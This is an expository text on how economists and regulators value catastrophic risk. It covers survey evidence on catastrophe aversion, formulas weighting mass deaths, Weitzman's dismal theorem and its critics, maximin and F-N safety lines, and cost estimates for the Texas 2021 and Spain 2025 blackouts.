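Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion when they asked people about nuclear accidents with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths: respondents focused on how many people the accident would kill and paid little attention to its probability. Christoph Rheinberger found no aversion when he asked about road accidents, which kill far fewer people at once. Many people also find nuclear accidents especially frightening, and those living nearby can do almost nothing to protect themselves, whereas car crashes are familiar and drivers feel they have some control over them. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot show whether the number of deaths, the dread or the lack of control caused the different results.

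Placing a higher value on preventing cancer deaths can't support a premium for mass death, because cancer kills people one at a time. Some regulators have proposed valuing a cancer death more highly than a sudden accidental death. HSE used double its normal value in 2001, and EPA staff proposed adding 50% in 2010. In a Taiwanese survey published in 2004, James Hammitt and Jin-Tan Liu found that people would pay about a third more to avoid a fatal cancer than to avoid a similar disease that was not cancer. Some of any cancer premium may reflect the months of illness before death, as well as dread.

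Dread doesn't always raise what people will pay for safety. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that people in Britain dread rail accidents considerably more than road accidents but would pay little extra to prevent them. This may be because people know how rare rail deaths are.

Terrorism combines dread, lack of control and someone to blame. In an American survey published in 2009, Kip Viscusi found that people valued preventing a terrorism death about as highly as preventing a traffic death, and nearly twice as highly as preventing a death in a natural disaster. The number of people killed at once can't alone explain these values, because terrorist attacks and natural disasters can both kill many people at once, while most traffic deaths happen one or two at a time.

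### Why concern per victim falls

Slovic and others have argued that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total rises, which they call psychic or psychophysical numbing. Similarly, people find it harder to notice a small increase in weight or brightness when there is already a lot. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than to save the same number in a camp of 250,000, where the benefit looked small beside the number still in danger. Later work by Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues suggests that thinking about those who can't be saved also makes helping feel less rewarding.

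A simple formula for this loss of sensitivity sets the badness of an accident that kills *d* people at *d*<sup>*γ*</sup>. If *γ* is 1, ten deaths are ten times as bad as one, whether or not they happen together. Deaths that happen together count for more if *γ* is above 1 and for less if it is below 1. In his road-safety study, Rheinberger estimated *γ* at 0.84, which makes a crash that kills six people about as bad as 4.5 separate deaths.

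A person with this attitude still considers a disaster with 1,000 deaths worse than one with 100, but about seven times worse rather than ten. She can be far more upset by an air crash than by any single car accident, yet care less about each passenger than about each driver. Headlines and public anger after a disaster are therefore compatible with numbing, since they reflect concern about the whole event rather than concern per victim.

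Dread can also hide numbing in smaller disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that people count a terrorist attack as twice as bad as an ordinary accident with the same number of deaths, and that *γ* is 0.84 for both. An attack that kills *d* people is then as bad as 2 × *d*<sup>0.84</sup> separate ordinary deaths, which is more than *d* if the attack kills fewer than about 76 people and less than *d* if it kills more. Given these same attitudes, a researcher who asked about 30 deaths would conclude that the public was catastrophe-averse, and one who asked about 10,000 would conclude the opposite.

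Small probabilities also make these results harder to interpret. Gary McClelland and colleagues found in 1993 that people facing an unlikely loss tended to offer either almost nothing for protection or much more than the expected loss. A news event can move people from one group to the other. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, people living near a Chinese nuclear plant thought an accident at their plant was much more likely than they had before, and found the risk less acceptable.

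### Refusing a one-in-a-billion risk

Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, asked members of a French economics research centre to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would receive €152,450. In 1998, 33 of 64 people refused, and in 2009, 77 of 120 did. Taken literally, a refusal implies that the person values their life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's yearly output in 1998. At the US Department of Transportation's VSL, an extra one-in-a-billion risk of death is valued at 1.4 cents.

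Most of these people had studied or taught statistics at graduate level, so ignorance of probability probably doesn't explain their answers. Chanel and Chichilnisky conclude that expected utility, the standard theory behind the VSL, gives too little weight to rare and terrible events. They propose a rule that combines expected utility with an extra response to extreme outcomes. But people who refused the pill presumably accept larger risks for much smaller rewards whenever they drive to a restaurant, as one participant who switched from refusing to accepting pointed out. The offer was also hypothetical, so participants gave up no real money by refusing.

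The participants were considering their own deaths, so their answers don't show whether 1,000 deaths together are worse than 1,000 apart. Family seemed to matter: of the 15 people who changed their answer between the two surveys, 12 went from accepting to refusing, and nine had had children in the meantime. The experiment suggests that some people won't accept money for an added risk of death, however small the risk offered. An analyst who relied on their answers would get an almost unlimited VSL for every hazard, including ordinary ones.

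### Paying to reduce a shared risk

Barbieri, Mazzanti and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Attitudes to Catastrophic Events*, surveyed 800 Italians about earthquakes, which have killed hundreds of people in Italy in recent decades. They asked people how much they would donate to a public body for work that reduced the risk of death, and how much they would pay for life insurance against an earthquake. People offered less for the public work than for the insurance. The average VSL was €4.2 million, compared with the €5.8 million baseline in the Italian survey on polluted industrial sites. The two surveys' methods differ too much for a close comparison, but the results show no sign that Italians would pay extra to prevent deaths that happen all at once.

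People may have offered little because they hoped others would pay, rather than because they cared little about the deaths. A donor pays the whole of her donation but gets only a small part of the benefit. Manfred Milinski and colleagues created a similar problem in a laboratory game. Six players had €40 each and ten rounds in which to contribute to a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it. Each player would finish with €20 if everyone contributed €2 a round, but with only €4 on average if nobody contributed. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. In later versions, groups did much better when the players could talk to each other.

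People may also mind a loss less when others suffer it too. Friedl and colleagues found that participants would pay more, on average, to insure against losses that struck each person separately than against losses that struck everyone together. *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2025) calls this tendency the "shared burden effect" and cites research in which people were less willing to buy earthquake insurance when the earthquake was described as a threat to the whole community. People may expect neighbours or the government to help after a local disaster, but nobody could count on such help after a global catastrophe.

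### What people say about AI and extinction

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the public how much it would pay to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Pollsters have asked about concern and policy. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters polled thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

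A Gallup question from 2025 comes closer to a price because it included a real tradeoff, slower AI development. Of the American adults who answered, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). But the question didn't specify how much slower, or what people would lose by it, so someone who would accept a month's delay and someone who would accept ten years could both agree.

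Answers may change when a question includes a dollar amount. EPIC (2025), an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, found that only 38% of Americans would pay $1 a month to combat climate change. About 30% would pay $10 or $20, and about 20% would pay $75 or $100. The median person would therefore pay less than $1 a month, but the fifth who would pay at least $75 bring the average to at least $15. VSL studies usually rely on averages, so a similar survey on AI could produce a large total even if most people would pay nothing.

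Economic models produce much larger figures. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a hypothetical planner would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This figure comes from assumptions about how much people value consumption and survival rather than from surveying the public.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about how bad human extinction would be. Participants thought extinction needed to be prevented, but did not generally think it was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity but allowed it to recover. This suggests that most people would not give much extra weight to the last deaths in an extinction.

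### From dozens of deaths to millions

Most of the problems in Rheinberger and Treich's review put fewer than 1,000 people at risk. For accidents of that size, the studies give reasonable grounds to doubt that the public wants a large premium. They don't justify the same conclusion for Event A, which is at least a thousand times larger.

Extending Rheinberger's formula to Events A and C shows the difficulty. With *γ* at 0.84, Event A's million deaths would count as about 110,000 separate deaths, and Event C's 5 billion as about 140 million, a thirty-sixth of the actual number. His estimate came from questions about one to six road deaths a year. A slightly different curve would fit the same answers but give a very different result for billions of deaths.

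A few studies have used larger death tolls. Itaoka found aversion in a study of nuclear accidents with up to 20,000 deaths, while Cass Sunstein found acceptance in a ranking exercise with up to 200 million. It is hard to know what people have in mind when they rank 200 million deaths against 2,000. People can struggle even with small and familiar harms. In a 2007 British survey, more than a fifth of those comparing two rail injuries answered as if the milder one were worse. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) suggests asking about bigger changes in risk, which people understand better, but this introduces other biases that researchers have to correct.

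The main obstacle, which better questions would not remove, is that very large disasters have consequences that small ones lack. After a rail crash that kills 30 people, hospitals still work, children still have relatives to look after them, and food still reaches the shops. A passenger who thinks 30 deaths together are no worse than 30 separate deaths is probably right about rail crashes. If a million Americans died in a few weeks, hospitals in the worst-hit places would be overwhelmed, and more people would die for lack of treatment. After Event C, much of the world might lose its supplies of food and power. We cannot infer how a passenger would value those further losses from her answer about rail crashes.

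## Arguments for and against a premium on mass death

Suppose 100 people will work at a chemical plant, and its owner can choose between two designs. With the first, each worker faces a separate 1% chance of dying in an accident. With the second, there is a 1% chance of an explosion that kills all 100, and otherwise everyone survives. Both designs have an expected death toll of one, so standard cost-benefit analysis treats them as equally bad. Adding a catastrophe-aversion premium would make the second design count as worse. Most people in surveys don't ask for such a premium, at least for accidents of ordinary size, but a government might still have good reasons to adopt one.

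### How fast a premium grows

The simplest way to add a premium is to set *γ* above 1 in Rheinberger's formula for the harm from *d* deaths, *d*<sup>*γ*</sup>. An analyst multiplies the harm of each possible death toll by its probability and adds up the results.

With *γ* at 1.2, the explosion scores 0.01 × 100<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 2.5. The separate risks have a 37% chance of killing nobody, a 37% chance of killing one worker, an 18% chance of killing two, and small chances of killing more, so they score about 1.1. By this measure, the explosion is more than twice as bad, although each worker is equally safe under both designs.

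Dividing the harm by the number of deaths gives the weight per death, *d*<sup>*γ*−1</sup>, which keeps rising as the event gets larger:

| *γ* | Rail crash, 30 deaths | Event A, 1 million deaths | Event C, 5 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 1.4 | 4 | 9 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 16 | 87 |
| 1.3 | 2.8 | 63 | 812 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 1,000 | 71,000 |

British Rail's old multiplier of 2.8 matches a *γ* of 1.3 for a crash that kills 30 people, and the 18% premium in the 2006 rail survey matches a *γ* of about 1.05. Both values look reasonable for a railway. For Event C, however, the lower value makes each death count three times and the higher value makes it count more than 800 times.

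At the US Department of Transportation's VSL, a measure that halved the yearly chance of Event A was worth $7.1 billion a year. The value rises to $28 billion with *γ* at 1.1 and $113 billion with *γ* at 1.2. HHS's low and high values for the VSL differ by a factor of about three, so a small change in *γ* can change the result more than all the uncertainty in the wage studies. More data would not settle the right value of *γ*, because choosing it is a judgment about how bad it is for people to die together.

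### What a premium costs

A premium can make everyone less safe. Suppose the plant's owner improves the second design until the chance of an explosion is only 0.5%. Each worker is now half as likely to die as under the first design, so any worker who thought only of her own safety would choose the second. But with *γ* at 1.2, the explosion still scores worse, at 1.26 against 1.13 for the separate risks. A regulator who applied the premium would reject the safer design until its chance of an explosion fell below about 0.45%.

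The same thing happens with public money. With *γ* at 1.2, a government would spend up to $225 million to prevent one expected death from Event A. If it took that money from road safety measures that prevent one death per $14.2 million, about 16 more people would die on the roads for each expected death it prevented from Event A.

A defender of the premium can reply that people care about more than their own risk of death. The workers may have families in the same town, and may accept a somewhat higher risk to avoid the possibility that the town loses all of them at once. This is fair, but depends on what the workers want, and Schelling's family on the four aircraft wanted the opposite.

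Deciding what counts as one event is also difficult in practice. Rheinberger and Treich define a catastrophe as a bunching of deaths, without requiring a common cause, time or place. Suppose a pandemic kills a million people over 50 weeks. With *γ* at 1.2, each death has a weight of 16 if the pandemic counts as one event, but about 7 if it counts as 50 weekly events of 20,000 deaths. The victims and the cause are the same, so it is hard to see why counting by week should roughly halve the harm.

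### Keeney's conflict between fairness and catastrophe aversion

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that a person who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths and prefers to spread risk evenly must also accept catastrophes.

For example, Ann might have a 3% risk of death and her neighbour Ben a separate 1% risk. A policy could give each of them a 2% risk instead.

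| Risks | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 1% | 96.03% | 3.94% | 0.03% |
| 2% and 2% | 96.04% | 3.92% | 0.04% |

Expected deaths are 0.04 whether or not the risk is shared. Sharing it makes exactly one death slightly less likely, and makes no deaths and two deaths slightly more likely. On death counts alone, sharing is better only if two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. Anyone with a *γ* above 1 thinks two deaths are more than twice as bad, so they have to oppose the fairer policy.

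Hammerton and colleagues (1982) posed the most extreme version of this choice in the British pilot study reported in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*. Most people preferred one certain death to a separate risk for each person. With *γ* at 1.2, the formula also rates the certain death as less bad, scoring it at 1 and the separate risks at 1.13 for a group of 100 people.

Critics of this result have mostly questioned what "fair" means. Suppose a coin decides whether Ann and Ben live, under one of three rules:

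| Rule | Heads | Tails | Risk to Ann | Risk to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die | 50% | 50% |
| Lottery | Only Ann lives | Only Ben lives | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed victim | Only Ann lives | Only Ann lives | 0% | 100% |

The lottery and the fixed victim both lead to one death, so any formula based only on the number of deaths rates them equally. Yet most people would think it much worse to choose Ben in advance. The lottery is fair before the event, because Ann and Ben have equal chances. Only shared fate is also fair after the event, because neither ends up better off than the other. Keeney and Winkler formalised this distinction in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985). In the same year, Rakesh Sarin proposed in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* to measure the two kinds of fairness separately and consider both alongside the number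 of deaths.

The lottery also avoids Keeney's conflict. It gives Ann and Ben equal chances and never kills them both, because one coin decides for both. Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent of one another. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018) points out that this limits the proof's relevance to real catastrophes, and extends the result to linked risks. The criticism seems right for most of the disasters at issue here. If an engineered virus threatens everyone equally, a government can try to prevent it without sacrificing fairness.

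Relying only on fairness before the event, or only on fairness after it, has odd consequences. Marc Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations* (2010), considers a change in the climate that is certain to do harm, though nobody knows who will gain and who will lose. If each person's prospects look no worse beforehand, an analyst who considers only fairness before the event will find nothing wrong. Judging fairness after the event avoids this mistake, but it sometimes means rejecting a policy that every individual prefers.

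Fleurbaey's method can also favour gambling with everyone's lives. It rates an unequal outcome by the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it. Let being alive count as 1 and being dead as 0, and suppose the analyst averages square roots to give extra weight to the worse off. If half the population dies, the average of the square roots is 0.5, which corresponds to an equal level of 0.25. A coin toss between everyone living and everyone dying scores 0.5. The method therefore ranks a 50% chance of extinction above the certain death of half of humanity. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) develops a more general version and applies it to catastrophic climate risk. Few people would accept the gamble, probably because extinction destroys things that the death of half of humanity would not.

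### Extra damage and large numbers

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues for giving mass death more weight. As Rheinberger and Treich report it, he imagines three environmental problems. One has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million Americans, one has a 50% chance of killing 400, and one is certain to kill 200. Expected deaths are 200 in every case, but Sunstein would deal with the threat to 200 million first. He thinks losing two-thirds of the population is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

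He is probably right, but that doesn't establish a premium on the number of deaths itself, because much of the extra harm would come from the collapse of government, hospitals and power supplies, and from the loss of the knowledge needed to restore them. If the same 200 million people died over several centuries in a million accidents with 200 deaths each, everything else could keep working. Someone who thinks this would be no worse than any other million accidents of that size has no aversion to large numbers as such, but wants the analyst to count the harm from the collapse.

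The distinction matters because an analyst can easily count the collapse twice. Suppose that after Event A, overwhelmed hospitals lead to another 200,000 deaths and the survivors lose $3 trillion of output. At Transportation's VSL, the million direct deaths come to $14.2 trillion and the further deaths to $2.8 trillion, so the total including lost output is about $20 trillion. An analyst who couldn't estimate the further damage might reasonably add 41% to the value of each direct death instead, and she would reach the same total. But if she estimated the damage and also added the 41%, she would count $5.8 trillion twice and get $25.9 trillion.

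Analysts sometimes put a premium into the VSL itself, where it is harder to notice. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge Richard Posner valued human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, which is 12 billion deaths at $28 million each. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he chose the high VSL to reflect the horror of extinction. Adding a separate premium for that horror to his total would count it twice.

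A formula like *d*<sup>*γ*</sup> is also a poor way to represent extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, with *γ* at 1.2, it rates a disaster that leaves 10 million survivors as 99.85% as bad as one that kills everyone. But the survivors might rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent all future generations. An analyst who thinks this difference matters needs a separate term for extinction.

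### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Extreme disasters can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even without a premium on deaths. Weitzman (2009) showed how in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, with a result he called the dismal theorem. The theorem concerns losses of consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, and he meant it to apply to any disaster whose worst case has no clear limit.

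The argument starts from the value of an extra dollar, which is higher for people who have less. Economists often assume this value is proportional to *C*<sup>−*η*</sup>, where *C* is consumption and *η* is usually around 2. If *η* is 2, people who lose 90% of their consumption value an extra dollar 100 times as much as before, and people who lose 99% value it 10,000 times as much.

An analyst values a guaranteed future dollar by multiplying its value in each possible future by the probability of that future and adding up the results. The total depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as losses get worse. A distribution has a thin tail if they fall exponentially or faster, and a fat tail if they fall more slowly. The probabilities below are only illustrations.

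| Consumption left | Value of a dollar | Probability, thin tail | Value × probability | Probability, fat tail | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in a billion billion | Almost 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The analyst can ignore every row after the first if the tail is thin, but if it is fat, each row adds ten times as much as the one before, and the total has no limit.

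Weitzman's main contribution was to explain why analysts should expect fat tails. Suppose they know the general shape of the distribution but must estimate its spread from a limited number of observations. The true spread might be much wider than their estimate, since extreme events are rare and may not have happened yet. When analysts average over all the spreads that could be right, extreme losses become more likely than under their best estimate. More data makes the tail thinner, but it remains fat. For climate change, Weitzman guessed at a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and stressed how crude these numbers were.

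Taken literally, the theorem means that people today should give up almost everything they have to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman didn't recommend this. He removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to something like a VSL for civilization as a whole. With *η* at 2, a value of 100 times yearly consumption per person, roughly an ordinary VSL, sets the minimum at 1% of current consumption, and a value of 1,000 times sets it at 0.1%. Lowering the minimum from 1% to 0.1% raises the total in the fat-tail columns above from 11 to 111. The total is now finite, but it depends almost entirely on the value of civilization, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

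### Replies to the theorem

William Nordhaus, who built one of the most widely used economic models of climate change, objected to Weitzman's assumption that the harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that the world could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might wipe out humanity. Weitzman's assumption implies that people should pay this however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>, but no society behaves that way.

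Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone doesn't make the expected loss of utility infinite. If the probability of very low consumption is proportional to *C*<sup>*k*</sup>, the expected loss is finite as long as *η* is less than *k* + 2. For example, it is finite when *k* is 1.5 and *η* is 2.5, but infinite when *k* is 1 and *η* is 3.5. He found that the tail of past collapses in consumption was not fat enough for the theorem to apply, but the historical record contains no global catastrophe, so it provides little evidence about one.

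His other objection was that the theorem includes no policies. If no policy could make the worst outcomes less likely, they shouldn't affect a government's choice. Likewise, the value of an AI safety measure depends on how much it lowers the probability of disaster, however bad the disaster is.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted the fat tail but put a limit on the value of an extra dollar. He compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of future warming that both give about a 10% chance of 4.5°C or more. Without a limit, the expected value of a dollar is 13 times today's value with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one. If the value stops rising at 5°C, where consumption has fallen by 83%, his formulas give 10.4 times today's value with the thin tail and 7.9 times with the fat one. The thin-tailed distribution then justifies more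 spending because it makes moderately bad warming more likely, with a 22% chance of at least 3°C compared with 16% for the fat-tailed one. If the value keeps rising until about 10°C or beyond, the fat tail justifies more. Pindyck concluded that a government can learn little about how much to spend from the shape of the tail alone.

Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that any limit can replace infinity with a finite number, but that the number may be enormous and will depend on a limit nobody can justify. Weitzman (2011) added that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

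Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, agrees partly with Weitzman and partly with his critics. He defends Weitzman against the complaint about missing policies, because no realistic climate policy can rule out the worst outcomes. Even without a fat tail, he adds, any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite when *η* is at least 1. But he agrees with the critics that the standard utility formula is the weak point. Another formula, which economists already use in finance, keeps the loss finite, and over a wide range of its parameter values the result depends little on the worst outcomes. At other values, the result can change by a factor of 100 million. Millner therefore thinks the theorem raises an ethical question about how bad a catastrophe would be, which mathematics can't answer.

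Millner also points out that Weitzman's model leaves out changes in population. It effectively measures the average wellbeing of whoever is alive. If a disaster painlessly killed half of humanity and left the rest as well off as before, the average wouldn't change, so the model would show no loss. He prefers to subtract a fixed "critical level" from each person's wellbeing and add up the results. If average wellbeing is 5 and the critical level is 2, each death lowers the total by 3, whether one person dies or a billion do. This approach counts mass death as a loss but includes no premium, so any extra harm has to come from the lower wellbeing of the survivors.

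### Choosing the policy with the least bad worst case

Some writers would stop weighing probabilities when the stakes are high enough and use the maximin rule instead. Under this rule, a government chooses the policy whose worst possible result is least bad.

Suppose that banning a technology costs $1 trillion, while allowing it either gains $10 trillion or loses $100 trillion. An analyst using the maximin rule, which compares only the worst outcomes, would choose the ban however unlikely the loss. An analyst comparing expected values would choose it only if the chance of the loss were above 10%. If that chance were one in a million, the ban would leave the public almost $11 trillion worse off in expectation.

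In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but thinks it can make sense in some circumstances. In several of these, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lead to the same choice, because the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the cost of prevention. The rule adds something to cost-benefit analysis only when regulators can't assign probabilities or when the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail. Even then, Sunstein hesitates if avoiding the worst case would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large benefits. For example, a new technology may offer a small chance of a miracle as well as a small chance of a disaster.

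Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, doubts that regulators are ever unable to assign probabilities. A pedestrian at a crossing has to walk or wait, and either choice implies some view of the danger. Regulators are in the same position, since doing nothing is also a decision. He recommends that agencies keep using cost-benefit analysis and add a careful explanation in words when a result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. This seems better than the maximin rule for most policies. But a pedestrian who walks shows only that she thinks the risk is below some level, and for a new technology, regulators may disagree about that level by a factor of a thousand.

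### Safety rules for accidents with many deaths

Regulators of chemical plants, railways and dams have had to decide how much weight to give accidents with multiple deaths without waiting for a theory. In several European countries they use a frequency-number diagram, which shows, for each number of deaths *N*, how often an accident that kills at least *N* people is likely to happen. The regulator draws a line on the diagram that the site should stay below. If the line requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be ten times rarer, its slope is −1 and it places no premium on mass death. A steeper line does include a premium and is called catastrophe-averse.

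British guidance has no premium of this kind. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive said that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major site should count as intolerable if likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts usually extend this point to other death tolls with a slope of −1.

Dutch policy on hazardous sites long used a slope of −2. The guideline limit was once in 100,000 years for accidents with at least 10 deaths, and once in 10 million years for those with at least 100. Local authorities could depart from it if they gave reasons. Swiss rules on major accidents also use a slope of −2, with a middle zone in which the authorities weigh the risk against other interests.

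A steep line can favour the more dangerous site. Suppose one Dutch plant is expected to have an accident that kills 100 people once in 5 million years, and another is expected to have one that kills 10 people once in 110,000 years. The first plant breaks the guideline and the second meets it, although the second has more than four times as many expected deaths. Rheinberger and Treich explain that the test is a kind of worst-case rule, since a site fails if it crosses the line at any point, however far below the line it is elsewhere. They also criticise such limits for having little basis in theory.

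Nobody designed these lines for national disasters, but extending them to Event A shows how much the slope matters. The British line would allow a million deaths once in 100 million years, and the Dutch line once in a million billion years, about 70,000 times the age of the universe.

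## Measuring infrastructure failure by lost output

Event B kills few people but cuts US output by 5% for a year, so safety rules that count deaths barely apply to it. Analysts value such a failure by what people could not produce, sell or buy while the power, payments or computers were down. They use several methods, and the estimates for the same blackout can differ by a factor of more than 100.

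### Lost sales and undelivered electricity

The most direct method is to add up what companies lost while they couldn't operate, which insurers call business interruption. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. In *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), the insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. The average loss per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines, and Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the total.

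Adding up company losses can understate or overstate what a country lost. Parametrix's figure leaves out smaller companies and the time stranded passengers lost. But when a passenger switches from a grounded airline to one still flying, the second airline gains much of what the first loses, and a total that counts only losses leaves out that gain.

Analysts can calculate the cost of a blackout by multiplying the electricity that customers didn't receive by the value of lost load, an estimate of what each missing unit costs them. *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, by Golding, Kumar and Mertens, applies this method to the February 2021 blackout, when extreme cold disabled power plants and gas supplies and more than 11 million Texans lost power. The shortfall averaged about 14,000 megawatts for 70.5 hours, or 987,000 megawatt-hours. The paper values each megawatt-hour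 at $6,733 for businesses, based on the output that firms produce with it, and at $117.60 for households. The total comes to $4.3 billion.

The household value is about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the ordinary retail price, so electricity that heats a home on a freezing night is valued no more highly than the same amount used on a mild afternoon. The total also leaves out at least 111 deaths, which would add $1.3 billion, or about 30%, at the US Department of Transportation's 2021 VSL of $11.8 million.

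Such cold reaches Texas about once a decade, so Golding and colleagues concluded that the state could justify spending up to $430 million a year to prevent a repeat. Counting the deaths, which their estimate leaves out, would raise the limit to about $560 million.

Analysts can value other services in the same way, by multiplying the length of an outage by the number of users and what each user loses per hour. The price of a service is often a poor guide to that loss. Drivers pay nothing to receive satellite navigation signals, for example, so an analyst has to estimate the extra time and fuel they would use without the signals. She also has to ask how long phone networks that take their timing from satellites could run on backup clocks.

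### Tracing shortages between industries

A blackout also hurts companies that never lose power, if their suppliers or customers do. Economists estimate these knock-on losses with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

Suppose power companies spend 20 cents on gas for every dollar of electricity they sell, and gas producers spend 10 cents on electricity for every dollar of gas. If households buy $100 million less electricity, power companies buy $20 million less gas. Gas producers then need $2 million less electricity, which lowers the demand for gas a little more, and so on. Total sales fall by about $122 million. With many industries, economists calculate all the rounds at once:

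*x* = (*I* − *A*)<sup>−1</sup>*F*

Here *F* lists final purchases from each industry, *A* lists what industries buy from one another per dollar of output, *I* is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1), and *x* is each industry's total output.

The Leontief model follows a loss back to suppliers. But a blackout does most of its damage to power companies' customers, such as factories that have to stop, so economists often combine the Leontief model with the Ghosh model, which follows a loss forward to customers. An inoperability model uses similar input-output tables but measures the share of normal output that each industry can't produce. A critical-input model assumes that if 1% of electricity is missing, every industry loses 1% of its output.

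Sprintson and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods*, applied these models to the Texas blackout. They measured the size of the outage in three ways, and estimated these losses beyond the electricity itself:

| Measure of the outage | Inoperability | Leontief and Ghosh | Critical input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households without power | $45 million | $118 million | $5.8 billion |
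| Electricity lost | $130 million | $340 million | $16.8 billion |
| Fall in night-time light seen by satellite | $100 million | $262 million | $13.0 billion |

Changing the model can alter the result by a factor of nearly 130, compared with about three for changing the measure of the outage. The quantity of missing electricity is also in dispute. Sprintson and Oughton used a figure about four times that of Golding and colleagues, though it covered two weeks rather than three days.

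The models' flaws are easier to see in a more extreme case, such as the United States going a year without electricity, gas or water. Sprintson and Oughton put final purchases of all three at $533 billion, less than 2% of GDP. In their Leontief and Ghosh results, each dollar of lost purchases leads to a total loss of about $2.77, so the year would cost about $1.5 trillion, or 5% of GDP. That is hard to believe, since almost nothing would work. Their critical-input model would give about $47 trillion, one and a half times GDP, probably because it counts sales between companies as well as final goods.

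These simple models also leave out people's ability to adapt. Companies can use up stocks, switch suppliers or work overtime later. Studies reviewed by Sprintson and Oughton found that omitting such responses can inflate loss estimates by 41%, or even nearly 70%. Computable general equilibrium models account for some of these responses by letting prices change and buyers choose substitutes. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) uses one to estimate how a power failure would affect trade between industries.

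The methods sometimes give closer results. For the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, the Department of Energy estimated a loss of $4 billion to $10 billion, and researchers using an inoperability model estimated up to $6.5 billion. The researchers had data on each day of the outage, and estimated that industries lost 26% of their normal output on the first day and 7% on the third.

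### Sales that come back

Economists can estimate the loss from a failure by comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without it. On April 28, 2025, all of mainland Spain lost power. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* uses the bank's records of card payments and cash withdrawals. For shop purchases by card, it compares the mainland with parts of Spain that kept their power. Across all forms of payment, household spending that day was 34% below normal. It then rose above normal for two days as people made purchases they had put off, which cut the net loss to 15% of a day's spending.

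Household spending makes up about 55% of Spain's GDP, so the net loss was about 8% of one day's GDP, or less than €400 million. This estimate assumes that the blackout did no harm to investment, exports or public services. According to Insurance Journal's *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), Spain's main business lobby put the loss at €1.6 billion and noted that refineries might need a week or more to restart fully and that some industrial ovens had been damaged. The government's preliminary upper limit was €800 million, about half of it from lower consumer spending, as Catalan News reported in *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). CaixaBank has the best evidence on spending, but its total is probably too low because it includes no factory losses.

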